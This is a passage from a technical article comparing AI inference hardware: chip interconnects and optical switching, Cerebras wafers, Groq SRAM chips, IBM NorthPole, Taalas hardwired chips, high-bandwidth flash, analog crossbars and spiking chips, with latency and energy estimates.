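A grid needs few links per chip, but messages between distant chips have to pass through many others. If Google's 9,216 chips formed a cube with about 21 on each side and links that wrap around the edges, the farthest pair would be around 30 hops apart. For decoding, Ma and Patterson recommend networks with more connections, such as trees, grids with more dimensions, or dragonflies, in which tightly connected groups have direct links to one another. These networks have shorter paths but may offer less of the bandwidth that training needs.

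In a network with two levels of switches, a message between racks passes through three switches. If each switch adds 300 nanoseconds, the message takes 600 nanoseconds longer than it would through a single switch. Adding chips can therefore make a model slower. Thürmer and colleagues simulated a model with 5 trillion weights and a context of 64,000 tokens on up to 512 accelerators. With conventional switches and one or four users, the model ran fastest on 64 accelerators.

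### Adding numbers inside the switch

In the fastest all-reduce for small messages, every GPU sends its data to all the others and adds up what it receives. With 64 GPUs, each sends 63 copies and receives 63. A switch can duplicate the data so that each GPU sends only one copy (multicast), or add the inputs itself and return only the sum (in-network reduction).

Multicast and summing in the switch save work for the sending and receiving GPUs, but they can't reduce the basic delay, because every message still has to travel from a GPU to the switch and on to another GPU. In the tests for *Every Microsecond Matters*, multicast made little difference or was slightly slower with only a few GPUs, but it kept an all-reduce among 64 GPUs within about 70% of the minimum. Summing in the switch helped mainly with larger messages and larger groups.

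NVIDIA's switches already do this, and Broadcom's can too, according to Techzine's *Broadcom launches Tomahawk Ultra with 250ns network latency*. It makes the switch more complicated, because the switch has to keep track of every group of chips and every unfinished sum. It also weakens security. Xu and colleagues point out that under the UALink standard, a switch has to decrypt protected data before adding it, so customers who share a system have to trust the switch.

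### Light instead of copper

Most optical links today turn electrical signals into light in a pluggable transceiver at the edge of the circuit board. Co-packaged optics move this conversion into the same package as the processor or switch, so the electrical signal travels millimetres instead of many centimetres. In the most compact version, the processor sits on top of the optical chip. Connections can then leave from anywhere under the processor instead of only along its edge.

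Madhavan and colleagues compare the options:

| | Plain copper | Pluggable optics | Optics stacked under the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | About 1 metre | Across a data centre | About 1,000 metres |
| Energy per bit | About 5 picojoules | More than 20 picojoules | 4.3 picojoules |
| Data per wire pair or fibre | 0.22 terabits per second | | 1.79 terabits per second |

Sending 900 gigabytes per second from a B300 would take 36 watts over copper links, 31 over stacked optics and more than 144 over pluggable optics. Stacked optics would therefore save only about 5 watts over copper, but they offer large gains in reach and bandwidth.

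Madhavan and colleagues simulated how much these gains would speed up prefill, the phase in which a model processes the prompt. They assumed four times the usual bandwidth, a scale-up network of up to 1,152 GPUs and no extra delay in the optical links. In one example, a model similar to DeepSeek's R1 processes 64 prompts of 128,000 tokens each. On one rack of 72 B300s, computation takes 56 seconds and communication takes 20 seconds. On four racks, computation falls to 14 seconds, but communication rises to 36 seconds because it uses the slower network between racks. Optical links cut communication to 2.3 seconds and make prefill overall 2.9 times as fast.

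The benefit almost disappears when computation is the bottleneck: it is 1% for prompts of a million tokens on 16 B300s. The team also simulated a complete service with a deliberately small group of GPUs for decoding. Optics reduced the wait for the first token by 12 to 20% for the slowest requests, but reduced the time to a finished answer by only 1 to 5%, because requests then queued for decoding.

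Replacing copper links with optical ones hardly reduces latency, because signals travel at about the same speed in both. Even a cable with no delay would save only 20 of the 810 nanoseconds. Optical links still need error correction, though they can avoid the retimers that a long copper link requires.

Removing the switch's electronics saves more. An ordinary switch reads the address on each packet and decides where to send it. An optical circuit switch connects one fibre to another, like an old telephone switchboard, and light passes through in about 10 nanoseconds. The switch is too slow to change its connections for every exchange, so Thürmer and colleagues propose configuring it once, when an operator installs a model. This works because the model repeats the same pattern of exchanges for every token. Spare ports provide shortcuts that let an all-reduce take fewer steps.

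They simulated 512 future accelerators in 16 racks, running models of 5 trillion weights with contexts of 5 million tokens.

| | Conventional switches | Optical circuits |
|---|---|---|
| A small all-reduce among 512 accelerators | 3.77 microseconds | 1.78 microseconds |
| Tokens per second for one user, model based on NVIDIA's Megatron | 458 | 698 |
| Tokens per second for one user, model based on GPT-OSS | 775 | 1,277 |

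These gains of 52 and 65% apply to a single user and a very large system. With 16 users, reading their contexts takes the Megatron model so long that the time saved falls from 34% to 7% of each step. For smaller models on 8 or 16 accelerators, speed improves by only 1 to 3%.

The conventional network in the comparison had reduced bandwidth between racks, but this explains little of the difference. In a test with the GPT-OSS model, giving that network full bandwidth shortened the exchanges by only 3%. A bigger uncertainty is the simulation's assumption that chips never run late and every expert gets its expected share of tokens. Nobody has yet built the system at this scale. Many of the authors work for Salience Labs, which develops optical switches.

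### A whole wafer as one processor

Manufacturers normally print dozens of large chips on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across and cut them apart, but the American company Cerebras leaves them joined as a single chip. Its WSE-3, from 2024, is a square about 21.5 centimetres wide with 900,000 small cores. Each core has its own SRAM, for a total of 44 gigabytes. Wires run across the strips where a saw would usually cut, so a core can send data to a neighbour across a strip as easily as to any other neighbour.

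A message takes about a nanosecond to move from one core to the next, and there are roughly 950 cores between opposite edges. Collecting a sum in the middle of the wafer and sending it back to the corners therefore takes almost 2 microseconds, which is no faster than the best possible exchange between GPUs. The wafer gains its advantage by keeping messages local. A layer that occupies a tenth of the wafer is about 300 cores across, so a sum over that area takes around 0.6 microseconds. The cores also start work as soon as data arrives, without launching a kernel.

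At a typical rate of one defect per 10 square centimetres, the wafer-sized WSE-3 would have about 46, so a design that needed every part to work would never succeed. Cerebras makes each core only about 0.05 square millimetres, so a defect destroys very little. The wafer has about 970,000 cores, and its network routes data around the broken and unused ones.

Heat is more manageable than the wafer's size suggests. The machine uses about 23 kilowatts, or 50 watts per square centimetre of silicon, while an H100 uses about 86 watts per square centimetre. But the middle of the wafer is too far from the edges to be powered from the side, so Cerebras brings in current through one face and cools the other with water.

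Memory capacity is the main weakness. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the SRAM on Cerebras's and Groq's chips, and that both companies later had to add external DRAM. Smaller transistors have not helped much, since Cerebras's WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes, only 10% more than its predecessor. At one byte per weight, storing DeepSeek-V3's weights takes 16 WSE-3 wafers but only three B300s, which hold 288 gigabytes each.

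A model spread across many wafers uses pipeline parallelism, which sends little data between them, so the slower links between wafers have little effect. In November 2024, Cerebras announced 969 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B, above the limit of 780 that Davies and colleagues calculated for 128 chips with HBM3. Cerebras may have used speculative decoding, which the calculated limit does not include.

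At two bytes per weight, this model fills at least 19 wafers. Reading all the weights at the WSE-3's stated 21 petabytes per second would take 39 microseconds per token, but at 969 tokens per second, each token takes about 1,030 microseconds. Most of that time probably goes to moving data between cores and wafers and waiting for earlier steps to finish.

OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras by 2028. Its first model on Cerebras machines, the small coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, ran at over 1,000 tokens per second. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol runs 14 times as fast on these machines, though smaller batches may account for some of that gain.

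### How tightly can chips be packed?

The silicon of 72 GPUs and their HBM takes up less than a fifth of a litre, but the system fills a whole rack because it also needs power converters, circuit boards, cables, switches and cooling. The rack uses about 125 kilowatts. To carry away that much heat, about 3 litres of water must flow through it every second, warming by 10°C. A GPU that uses 1,400 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,750 amperes, so the converters that supply this voltage have to sit next to it, or the wiring would waste too much power.

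On a flat floor, the number of chips within a given distance grows with the square of that distance. If each rack needs 3 square metres, including aisles:

| Distance from the centre | One-way signal time | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 50 nanoseconds | 7,500 | 13 megawatts |
| 100 metres | 500 nanoseconds | 750,000 | 1.3 gigawatts |

Stacking racks on several floors puts more chips within a given distance of each other. But as in a stack of memory chips, the heat grows faster than the surface area, and all the pipes and power cables have to pass through that surface.

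Distance within a small hall currently adds little delay. A signal takes 50 nanoseconds to travel 10 metres, a sixth of the time it takes to pass through one 300-nanosecond switch.

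## What is gained by putting memory next to the arithmetic?

When a model generates text, its chips spend part of the time fetching weights. Faster links between chips don't shorten that time, so some designers move the memory closer to the arithmetic or build the weights into the arithmetic circuits. Most of the resulting chips still read each weight from a memory before using it, so they depart only partly from the von Neumann layout.

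| Design | Where the weights are | Departure from the von Neumann layout |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash | Flash chips stacked beside the processor | None, just a larger memory |
| Memory stacked on logic | A separate chip directly above or below the processor | Small: the same fetch over a shorter path |
| Processing in memory | DRAM chips that contain small processors | Partial: a main processor still does the rest of the work |
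| Groq | SRAM on the processor chip | Partial: the chip still reads every weight |
| IBM NorthPole | SRAM inside every core | Partial, but the weights are closer still |
| Taalas | The circuit itself | Complete for the weights, but not for the context |

Cerebras's wafers belong in the same row as Groq's chips. Analog arrays, which also compute where they store the weights, are a separate family.

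### Processors in or beside the memory

A DRAM chip consists of many banks, which together can read data far faster than the chip's connections can carry it. Processing in memory uses this bandwidth by placing a small processor at each bank or group of banks. Ma and Patterson distinguish it from processing near memory, in which the processor is on a separate chip close by. They prefer processing near memory for data centres, although its bandwidth is lower.

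| | Processing in memory | Processing near memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per watt, compared with standard memory | 5–10 times | 2–5 times |
| Piece of the model each processor works on | 32–64 MB | 16–32 GB |
| Logic circuits | Slower and less efficient, if made in a DRAM process | Normal |
| Memory capacity | Lower, because the processors take up space | Unaffected |

Ma and Patterson's main objection to processing in memory is that it requires cutting a model into very small pieces. At one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B would need 6,300 to 12,700 pieces, compared with 13 to 26 for processing near memory. The small pieces should rarely need each other's results, which is hard to arrange when a single matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights fills a memory bank. Ma and Patterson also doubt that a memory chip can supply enough power and cooling for the arithmetic. They think processing in memory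 could suit phones, which run small models for one user.

Samsung tested processing in memory in 2021 with a modified HBM chip. Operations limited by memory ran 11.2 times as fast as with ordinary HBM, but whole applications, such as speech recognition, ran only 3.5 times as fast. The models in those tests were far smaller than today's language models.

Processing near memory includes stacking memory on logic. Ordinary HBM connects to a processor along the processor's edge, while a stacked chip can connect across its whole area through vertical wires. In the simplest version, designers put arithmetic units into the bottom layer of an HBM stack. The bandwidth stays the same, so a single user gets little extra speed, but Ma and Patterson expect this design to cut the power used to move data by a factor of two to three. This is consistent with the A100 figures given earlier, where removing the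 overhead on the processor chip would cut the energy of a read by a factor of 2.8.

A custom design with more vertical wires could also raise the bandwidth. The main drawback is heat, as in any stack of chips. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage, which is acceptable because decoding needs so little arithmetic per byte. Their multiples are rough estimates, and they don't give speeds for a language model running on such a chip.

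### SRAM with a fixed schedule

The American company Groq designed its first chips to hold a model's weights entirely in SRAM. The current chip, Groq 3, has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA, which now sells it. That is nearly seven times the HBM bandwidth of NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, but Rubin's HBM holds more than 500 times as much data.

Groq's other main idea was to plan everything in advance. A GPU works out as it runs which thread goes next and which message gets a busy link. Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into machine instructions, works this out beforehand, down to the clock cycle. The chips don't need to request data or confirm it is ready, because the schedule fixes when each piece leaves and arrives. A chip can also send the first 320 bytes of a result while still computing the rest.

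This only works if the chips stay synchronized. Abts, Kimmell and colleagues (2022) tested Groq's first generation of chips in *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning*. They timed 100,000 exchanges on each of seven links inside a server, and the delay was always between 209 and 228 clock cycles. They also ran BERT-Large, an early language model, 24,240 times on four chips. In 99% of runs the result arrived within 1,225 microseconds, and the slowest took no more than 1,300. When GPUs train a model together, some can reach the same exchange hundreds of microseconds after others.

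In August 2026, Artificial Analysis tested a Groq 3 system in one of NVIDIA's data centres with Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model without experts. NVIDIA reports that the system generated a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context. It was no faster with 10,000 tokens, because it can read even a long context from SRAM almost instantly. NVIDIA says this is four times the speed of the nearest competing platform, which ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) takes to be Cerebras's.

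NVIDIA's own test on coding questions gave 4,767 tokens per second. The difference suggests that the system used speculative decoding, since code is easier to predict than other text.

A rack of 256 Groq 3 chips can read 40 petabytes per second, so it can read all of Gemma's weights, at two bytes each, in less than 2 microseconds. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds, so reading the weights takes up less than 1% of that time. The rest goes to arithmetic, moving results between chips, and steps that have to wait for earlier ones.

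The fixed schedule makes the chip less flexible. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts depends on the text, and the compiler can't know the text in advance, so the engineers have to fit changing work into a fixed schedule. They also need extra chips to connect the Groq chips to GPUs, which don't follow the schedule.

### How many SRAM chips does a trillion-weight model need?

Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 61 layers and about a trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion per token. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about a terabyte.

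1. Each Groq 3 chip holds 500 megabytes, so the weights alone fill 2,000 chips, or nearly eight racks.
2. Eight full racks have 2,048 chips, which leaves 24 gigabytes for the users' contexts. At 70 kilobytes per token, as in DeepSeek-V3, that is about 340,000 tokens, or three users with 100,000 tokens each.
3. If each layer has its own group of chips, a group has about 33 chips.

Groq's first chips held only 231 megabytes each, so storing the same model's weights would have taken more than 4,300 of them. Four Rubin GPUs, with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, can hold those weights.

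More chips mean more links to cross. For Groq's first generation, Abts and colleagues calculate 722 nanoseconds per hop and three hops for an all-reduce among up to 256 chips, or about 2.2 microseconds. Suppose Kimi K2 needs two of these per layer and one more hop to reach the next layer's chips:

time per layer = 2 × 2.17 + 0.72 ≈ 5.1 microseconds

Over 61 layers, this comes to about 308 microseconds of waiting per token. Reading the active weights adds 6.5 microseconds if each group of 33 chips shares the work evenly. The system would generate about 3,200 tokens per second and spend 98% of its time waiting for messages.

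By the same formula, a rack of 72 GPUs with the fast all-reduce of 2.4 microseconds would generate about 2,900 tokens per second. The SRAM saves about 50 microseconds of reading per token, but the extra hops between layers use up most of that. The fixed schedule probably helps more than the SRAM, because Groq chips don't launch hundreds of kernels per token. On GPUs, those launches can add a millisecond, which the formula leaves out.

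Splitting every layer across all 2,000 chips would make the system slower. Messages in Groq's larger first-generation networks need up to five hops, so an all-reduce would take about 3.6 microseconds and waiting would rise to 440 microseconds per token. Groq 3 has more and faster links than the first generation, so its exchanges should be faster than in this example.

### Memory in every core

IBM's NorthPole, a research chip from 2023, has 256 cores, each with its own SRAM, and uses no external memory. Each core works mainly on the weights it holds, so most data travels a very short distance. In IBM's tests with ResNet-50, a network that classifies images, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable 12-nanometre process, and its latency was 1/22 of the GPU's.

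In 2024, a language model with 3 billion weights ran on 16 NorthPole chips. Each user received a token in less than a millisecond, and the system generated 28,356 tokens per second. The chips used 672 watts, or 24 millijoules per token. NorthPole generated 73 times as many tokens per joule as the GPU with the lowest latency in the tests. Part of this gain comes from storing each weight in only 4 bits.

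Limited capacity is again the main drawback, because a NorthPole chip has only 224 megabytes of memory. In 2025, IBM described a rack of 288 chips that could run three copies of a model with 8 billion weights. Each copy served 28 users with contexts of about 2,000 tokens, and each user received a token every 2.8 milliseconds. The rack could hold only one model with 70 billion weights.

### A chip for a single model

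The Toronto company Taalas builds a model's weights into the wiring and transistors of a chip. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), these chips don't have to fetch weights from HBM. They still need ordinary memory for the context, which changes with every token.

Hardwiring also saves space. SRAM usually uses six transistors per bit, so storing an 8-bit weight takes 48. Taalas's first chip, HC1, has 53 billion transistors for the 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, or fewer than seven per weight, including those that do the arithmetic. At that density, a trillion weights would take about 125 chips instead of 2,000.

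Taalas reports that its HC1 chip generates more than 17,000 tokens per second for one user, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That is about 59 microseconds per token, or less than 2 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. A group of GPUs could barely complete one all-reduce in 2 microseconds, but HC1 doesn't need any because the whole model is on one chip.

Taalas lists a 2.5-kilowatt server for HC1. Even if one user had the whole server, each token would take 0.15 joules. An A100, a GPU made with a similar process, takes 0.84 joules to read 8 gigabytes of weights from HBM.

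CNX Software (2026) reports that HC1 is about ten times as fast as Cerebras's chip, uses a tenth of the power, and costs a twentieth as much to build. These comparisons somewhat overstate HC1's advantage. Taalas has acknowledged that the chip stores its weights in only 3 or 6 bits, which makes the model's answers worse. The speed test also used short contexts.

Larger models would have to be spread over several chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At that speed, each layer would have only 1.4 microseconds, so the messages between chips would have to be few and fast.

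The main drawback of hardwiring is that the model can't change. Llama 3.1 8B was a year and a half old when Taalas presented HC1 in February 2026. Customers can adjust the model with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the results of the fixed ones, but they can't replace it with a better one. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) puts the time from a finished model to a chip design at two months. A hardwired chip therefore best suits a model that many people will use for a year or more. It is a poor fit for reinforcement learning because training keeps changing the weights of the model that generates the attempts.

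### More memory instead of faster memory

High-bandwidth flash takes the opposite approach to SRAM. Flash is the memory used in phones and solid-state drives, which holds much more data per chip than DRAM. Manufacturers would stack flash chips like the DRAM in HBM and place the stacks close to the processor. Ma and Patterson give these rough figures for one stack:

| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
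|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB per second | 1,638 GB per second |
| Power | Up to 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Time to start a read | Microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Number of writes it survives | Low | High |

They argue that flash would give each chip ten times the memory, so a model would need fewer chips and fewer exchanges between them. Weights are well suited to flash because they don't change while a model is in use. A model can also read large collections of documents from flash. Data that changes with every token would wear flash out, so a system still needs some DRAM.

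For Kimi K2, the three kinds of memory compare as follows. The flash column assumes one processor with eight stacks.

| | Groq 3 SRAM | HBM4 on Rubin GPUs | High-bandwidth flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors needed to hold the weights | 2,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Time to read the active weights for one token | 6.5 microseconds | 360 microseconds | 2,400 microseconds |

A single processor with flash would not exchange data with other processors, but the time it takes to read memory would limit it to about 410 tokens per second.

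The delay at the start of each read matters less if the processor can request data early. It can do so in a model without experts, because it always needs the weights in the same order. In a mixture of experts, the router chooses the experts only when a token reaches their layer, so the processor can't know earlier which experts' weights it will need. If it then had to wait 20 microseconds in each of 61 layers, it would lose 1.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.12 milliseconds if each wait were 2 microseconds.

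Published estimates span that range. *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (Yu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) assumes 20 microseconds. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 to 2 microseconds for reading a page of modern flash that stores one bit per cell.

Yu and colleagues measured how fast GPUs perform individual operations and used the results to simulate systems with flash. For systems without flash, the simulated times were within 2% of real ones on average. They then simulated GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model, working through long conversations on 16 B200s. In the simulation, adding flash cut the total time from 42 hours to 6.5 and the energy by 62%, because the GPUs could keep old contexts in memory instead of reloading or recomputing them.

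However, users' average wait per token rose from 151 to 282 milliseconds, partly because more users shared the GPUs. The weights also took two bytes each, which left less HBM for contexts than a more compact format would have.

In simulations of the smaller Qwen3-32B on one B200, flash reduced the total time by 21% but increased energy use by 16%. Writing contexts to flash would also have worn it out in about a year. Scheduling that kept contexts in place until their next use extended its life to nearly 14 years, assuming each cell survives 100,000 writes.

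Oliveira and colleagues keep only the weights in flash. Their controller starts the next large read before the processor finishes with the current one, which hides much of the delay. Reading gradually disturbs the stored charge, so after 100,000 to a million reads of a block, the controller has to copy its contents elsewhere, which takes about 55 milliseconds. They add a spare section to each flash chip so that the copying doesn't hold up other reads.

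They report that their design needs 3.1 times fewer GPU packages than an HBM-only system to generate a token every 50 milliseconds. That is 20 tokens per second for each user, less than half the speed of most leading models. High-bandwidth flash would make large models cheaper to run but would do little to speed up a single chain of reasoning.

### Is SRAM enough on its own?

Ma and Patterson consider SRAM-only chips insufficient for language models, but such chips have attracted a lot of money. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia* that NVIDIA paid Groq $20 billion to license its technology and hire most of its staff. NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that Groq 3 racks were in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud to use them.

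The way NVIDIA uses the chips mostly supports Ma and Patterson. A Groq 3 rack has 128 gigabytes of SRAM and up to 12 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, attached through helper chips and conventional processors. NVIDIA also recommends pairing it with a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, which has 20.7 terabytes of HBM. In one arrangement, the GPUs store the contexts and compute the attention blocks, while the Groq chips run the feed-forward blocks. In another, a small model on the Groq chips generates candidate tokens and a large model on the GPUs checks them.

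Splitting each layer between two racks adds latency. If a round trip between a GPU and a Groq chip took 16 to 24 microseconds, as it does between today's GPU servers, the round trips for 61 layers would take 1.0 to 1.5 milliseconds per token. That alone would limit a single user to between 700 and 1,000 tokens per second. NVIDIA advertises 400 tokens per second for models with trillions of weights, far less than Gemma reached on Groq chips.

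At that speed, NVIDIA says, the combined system generates up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72. But the GB200 NVL72 uses an older generation of GPUs, so much of the gain may come from the new GPUs. NVIDIA estimates that Rubin GPUs alone bring in five times as much revenue per megawatt as the older system, and that adding Groq chips doubles that revenue. ServeTheHome reports that the Groq chips help most at the highest speeds per user, but that the system generates fewer tokens per watt overall as more work moves to them.

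Patel and colleagues had long argued that Groq's chips were uneconomical for serving many users on their own, because the weights leave little SRAM for contexts. According to ServeTheHome, one rack can generate 11,000 tokens per second running Gemma 4 31B. If this is the total for all users, the rack's 256 chips can serve only about three people at once at the speed Artificial Analysis measured. In *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, Peddie also considers the economics unproven in large deployments.

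Other makers of unconventional chips are pairing their technology with GPUs too. AMD and Cerebras are working to combine Cerebras's wafers with AMD's GPU racks. In August 2026 AMD agreed to buy Taalas, whose technology it plans to combine with its GPUs (AMD, 2026).

Still, SRAM-based machines can run large models if customers pay for enough of them, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's wafers. SRAM chips also need no HBM, which is scarce. Patel and colleagues point out that NVIDIA can therefore sell Groq 3 chips without making fewer GPUs.

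SRAM capacity has grown slowly, from 230 megabytes on Groq's first chip to 500 on Groq 3, despite a much newer manufacturing process. Patel and colleagues say NVIDIA plans to stack DRAM directly on a later chip, the LP40, and they expect this DRAM to be only slightly slower than SRAM.

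## Can analog, spiking or optical processors do better than digital chips?

Taalas's hardwired chip never has to fetch its weights, but nobody can change them. An analog array also computes where it stores its weights, but engineers can reprogram it. Researchers have also proposed using spiking chips, which imitate the way neurons signal, and optical chips, which calculate with light, for AI.

### Multiplying with resistors

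A digital chip represents a number as a pattern of bits, while an analog chip represents it as the strength of a voltage or current. The basic analog circuit for AI is the crossbar, a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor wherever a row crosses a column. Each resistor stores a weight as its conductance, the inverse of its resistance.

To multiply, the chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each resistor is its conductance times the voltage on its row. All the resistors in a column feed into one wire, where their currents add up, by Kirchhoff's current law. The current from column j is therefore

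I_j = G_1j · V_1 + G_2j · V_2 + … + G_nj · V_n

For example, conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens with inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts produce currents of 0.2 and 0.6 microamperes, which add up to 0.8 microamperes in the column. All the columns work at once, so a grid of 256 by 256 resistors does 65,536 multiplications and adds the results in a single step. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually give each weight two resistors and subtract one current from the other.

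Several devices that keep their state without power can serve as the resistor. A memristor changes its resistance according to the current that has passed through it, often because a thin conducting filament grows or shrinks inside it. A phase-change device contains a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass, and heat pulses set the proportion of each. A flash transistor conducts more or less depending on the charge trapped in it.

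Weights stay in place, but results still have to move between crossbars. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* describes a processor layout in which an on-chip network joins several crossbars.

### The cost of conversion

The rest of the computer is digital, so every row needs a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) and every column an analog-to-digital converter (ADC). An N-by-N grid does N² multiplications with 2N conversions, so larger grids need fewer conversions per multiplication.

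Even so, converting between digital and analog signals can take most of the energy. This budget uses round, illustrative numbers. Each resistor uses 2 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), based on 0.2 volts across 5 microsiemens for 10 nanoseconds. A DAC uses 1 picojoule and an 8-bit ADC uses 5, with each extra bit doubling the ADC's energy.

| | 256 × 256 grid, 8-bit results | 1,024 × 1,024 grid, 8-bit results | 256 × 256 grid, 12-bit results |
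|---|---|---|---|
| Resistors | 131 pJ | 2,097 pJ | 131 pJ |
| Converters | 1,536 pJ | 6,144 pJ | 20,736 pJ |
| Share of energy used for conversion | 92% | 75% | 99% |
| Energy per multiply-accumulate | 0.025 pJ | 0.008 pJ | 0.32 pJ |

An exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers needs 24 bits, so an 8-bit converter discards most of the detail. Larger grids produce a wider range of results and lose voltage along their longer wires.

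The energy saved compared with a GPU depends on how many users share each read of the weights. An A100 uses about 1.4 picojoules for a multiply-accumulate and 105 to fetch a one-byte weight from HBM. For a single user, the small grid with 8-bit results would use about 4,000 times less energy. If 128 users share the read, the GPU's total falls to 2.2 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, and the grid's advantage shrinks to about 90 times with 8-bit results or 7 times with 12-bit results. These ratios cover only multiplication by the model's weights, not the rest of its computation.

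### Noise, drift and slow writing

A resistor rarely ends up at exactly the conductance an engineer wants, and it fluctuates from one reading to the next. Phase-change devices also drift as the glassy part of the material settles:

G(t) = G₀ · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

With a drift exponent ν of 0.05, a device loses about 43% of its conductance between the first second and the end of the first day. The chip can correct the average loss by scaling up its results, but individual devices drift at different rates. Chen and colleagues describe noise, drift and non-linearity as largely unresolved barriers to large crossbars for many newer memory technologies.

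Writing is slow because a chip usually has to set each device with repeated pulses and check the result. This is acceptable for weights that stay the same for months, but it doesn't work for attention, which adds new data to the stored context with every token.

*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) proposes storing the context in gain cells, which are quick to write and hold a value as charge on a tiny capacitor. But the charge leaks away, and the 2024 preprint gives a time constant of 5 milliseconds for the silicon version. At 50 tokens per second, a silicon cell would have less than 2% of its charge left by the next token. A different type of transistor could hold the charge for orders of magnitude longer.

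### An 8-billion-weight model on analog chips

*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a cluster of 16 analog flash chips. The chips multiplied by the attention and feed-forward weights, and digital hardware did the rest. The paper compared Llama 3 8B with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Score on digital hardware | Score with analog chips | Time per answer | Energy per answer |
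|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8% | 51.2% | | |
| LLaDA-8B, 64 passes | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.73 seconds | 0.41 joules |
| LLaDA-8B, 256 passes | 70.2% | 62.8% | 2.81 seconds | 1.59 joules |
| LLaDA-8B, 512 passes | 74.1% | 71.2% | 5.58 seconds | 3.15 joules |

Llama lost almost a third of its score. The chips' errors were equivalent to randomly changing each weight by about 15%. Llama could tolerate only about 3% before its performance fell by 2%, while LLaDA could tolerate 9%.

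Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to when each model finalizes a token. When noise makes Llama produce a wrong word, every later word builds on the mistake. LLaDA fills in its highest-confidence words first and leaves the others until it has more context. The team also tested a much smaller diffusion model, forcing it to finalize a token either at the start or eight rounds later. Finalizing the token later cut the rate of subsequent mismatches from 84% to 27%.

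The paper doesn't give the energy a GPU would use for the same answers, so it doesn't show how much energy the analog chips save. Its results cover a larger model than most earlier work. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), studies of analog hardware for large language models had used models of 1 to 3 billion weights. That paper proposes dividing a mixture-of-experts model between analog and digital hardware.

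Training on analog chips is harder than running a finished model, because each step has to change the weights by tiny amounts. In many devices, a pulse that raises the conductance and one that lowers it differ in the size of their effect, so equal numbers of each still shift the weight. Training can also wear out the devices. A run of a million steps could write to each device a million times, ten times as many writes as Yu and colleagues assumed flash could survive.

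Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024) write in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* that earlier methods either added up the gradients digitally, which limits speed, or needed an almost perfectly set reference conductance. The paper's two new algorithms do not need a precise reference, but they still depend on devices with low enough noise and long enough life. Analog chips can train small networks in principle, but the language models they run were trained on digital hardware.

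### Spiking chips

An artificial neuron in an ordinary network outputs a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron adds up incoming signals over time and sends a brief pulse, or spike, only when the total crosses a threshold. Otherwise the total gradually decays. Neuromorphic chips, modeled on the brain, save energy by computing only when a spike arrives. They also store each neuron's weights and state in memory beside the circuit that uses them.

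Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 such cores, each with up to 8,192 neurons. Intel combined 1,152 of the chips in Hala Point, a system the size of a microwave oven with 1.15 billion neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. Its memory bandwidth is 16 petabytes per second, but its chips exchange only 5 terabytes per second. At 31 megabytes per chip, the system has only about 36 gigabytes of SRAM, an eighth of the memory of one B300 GPU.

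Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran a language model with 370 million weights on 24 of these chips. The model suits the hardware unusually well. Its main weights can take only three values, which replaces multiplications with additions, and it summarises earlier text in a state of fixed size instead of a growing context. These are measured results for one user:

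| Hardware and model | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips, special model | 41.5 | 0.41 joules |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, transformer with 500 million weights | 13–15 | 0.8–1.2 joules |
| NVIDIA H100, special model | 13–14 | 10 joules |
| NVIDIA H100, transformer with 370 million weights | 21–23 | 5.5–8.2 joules |

The comparison with the H100 is much less impressive than it looks, because the GPU spent almost all of its time on overhead. At two bytes per weight, it could read the whole transformer in 0.22 milliseconds, which would allow about 4,500 tokens per second, but it reached half a percent of that. In the tests described earlier, an H100 ran a model 20 times as large at 67 tokens per second. The Jetson, a small 15-watt GPU, is a fairer baseline. The Loihi figures also leave out the layers that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers.

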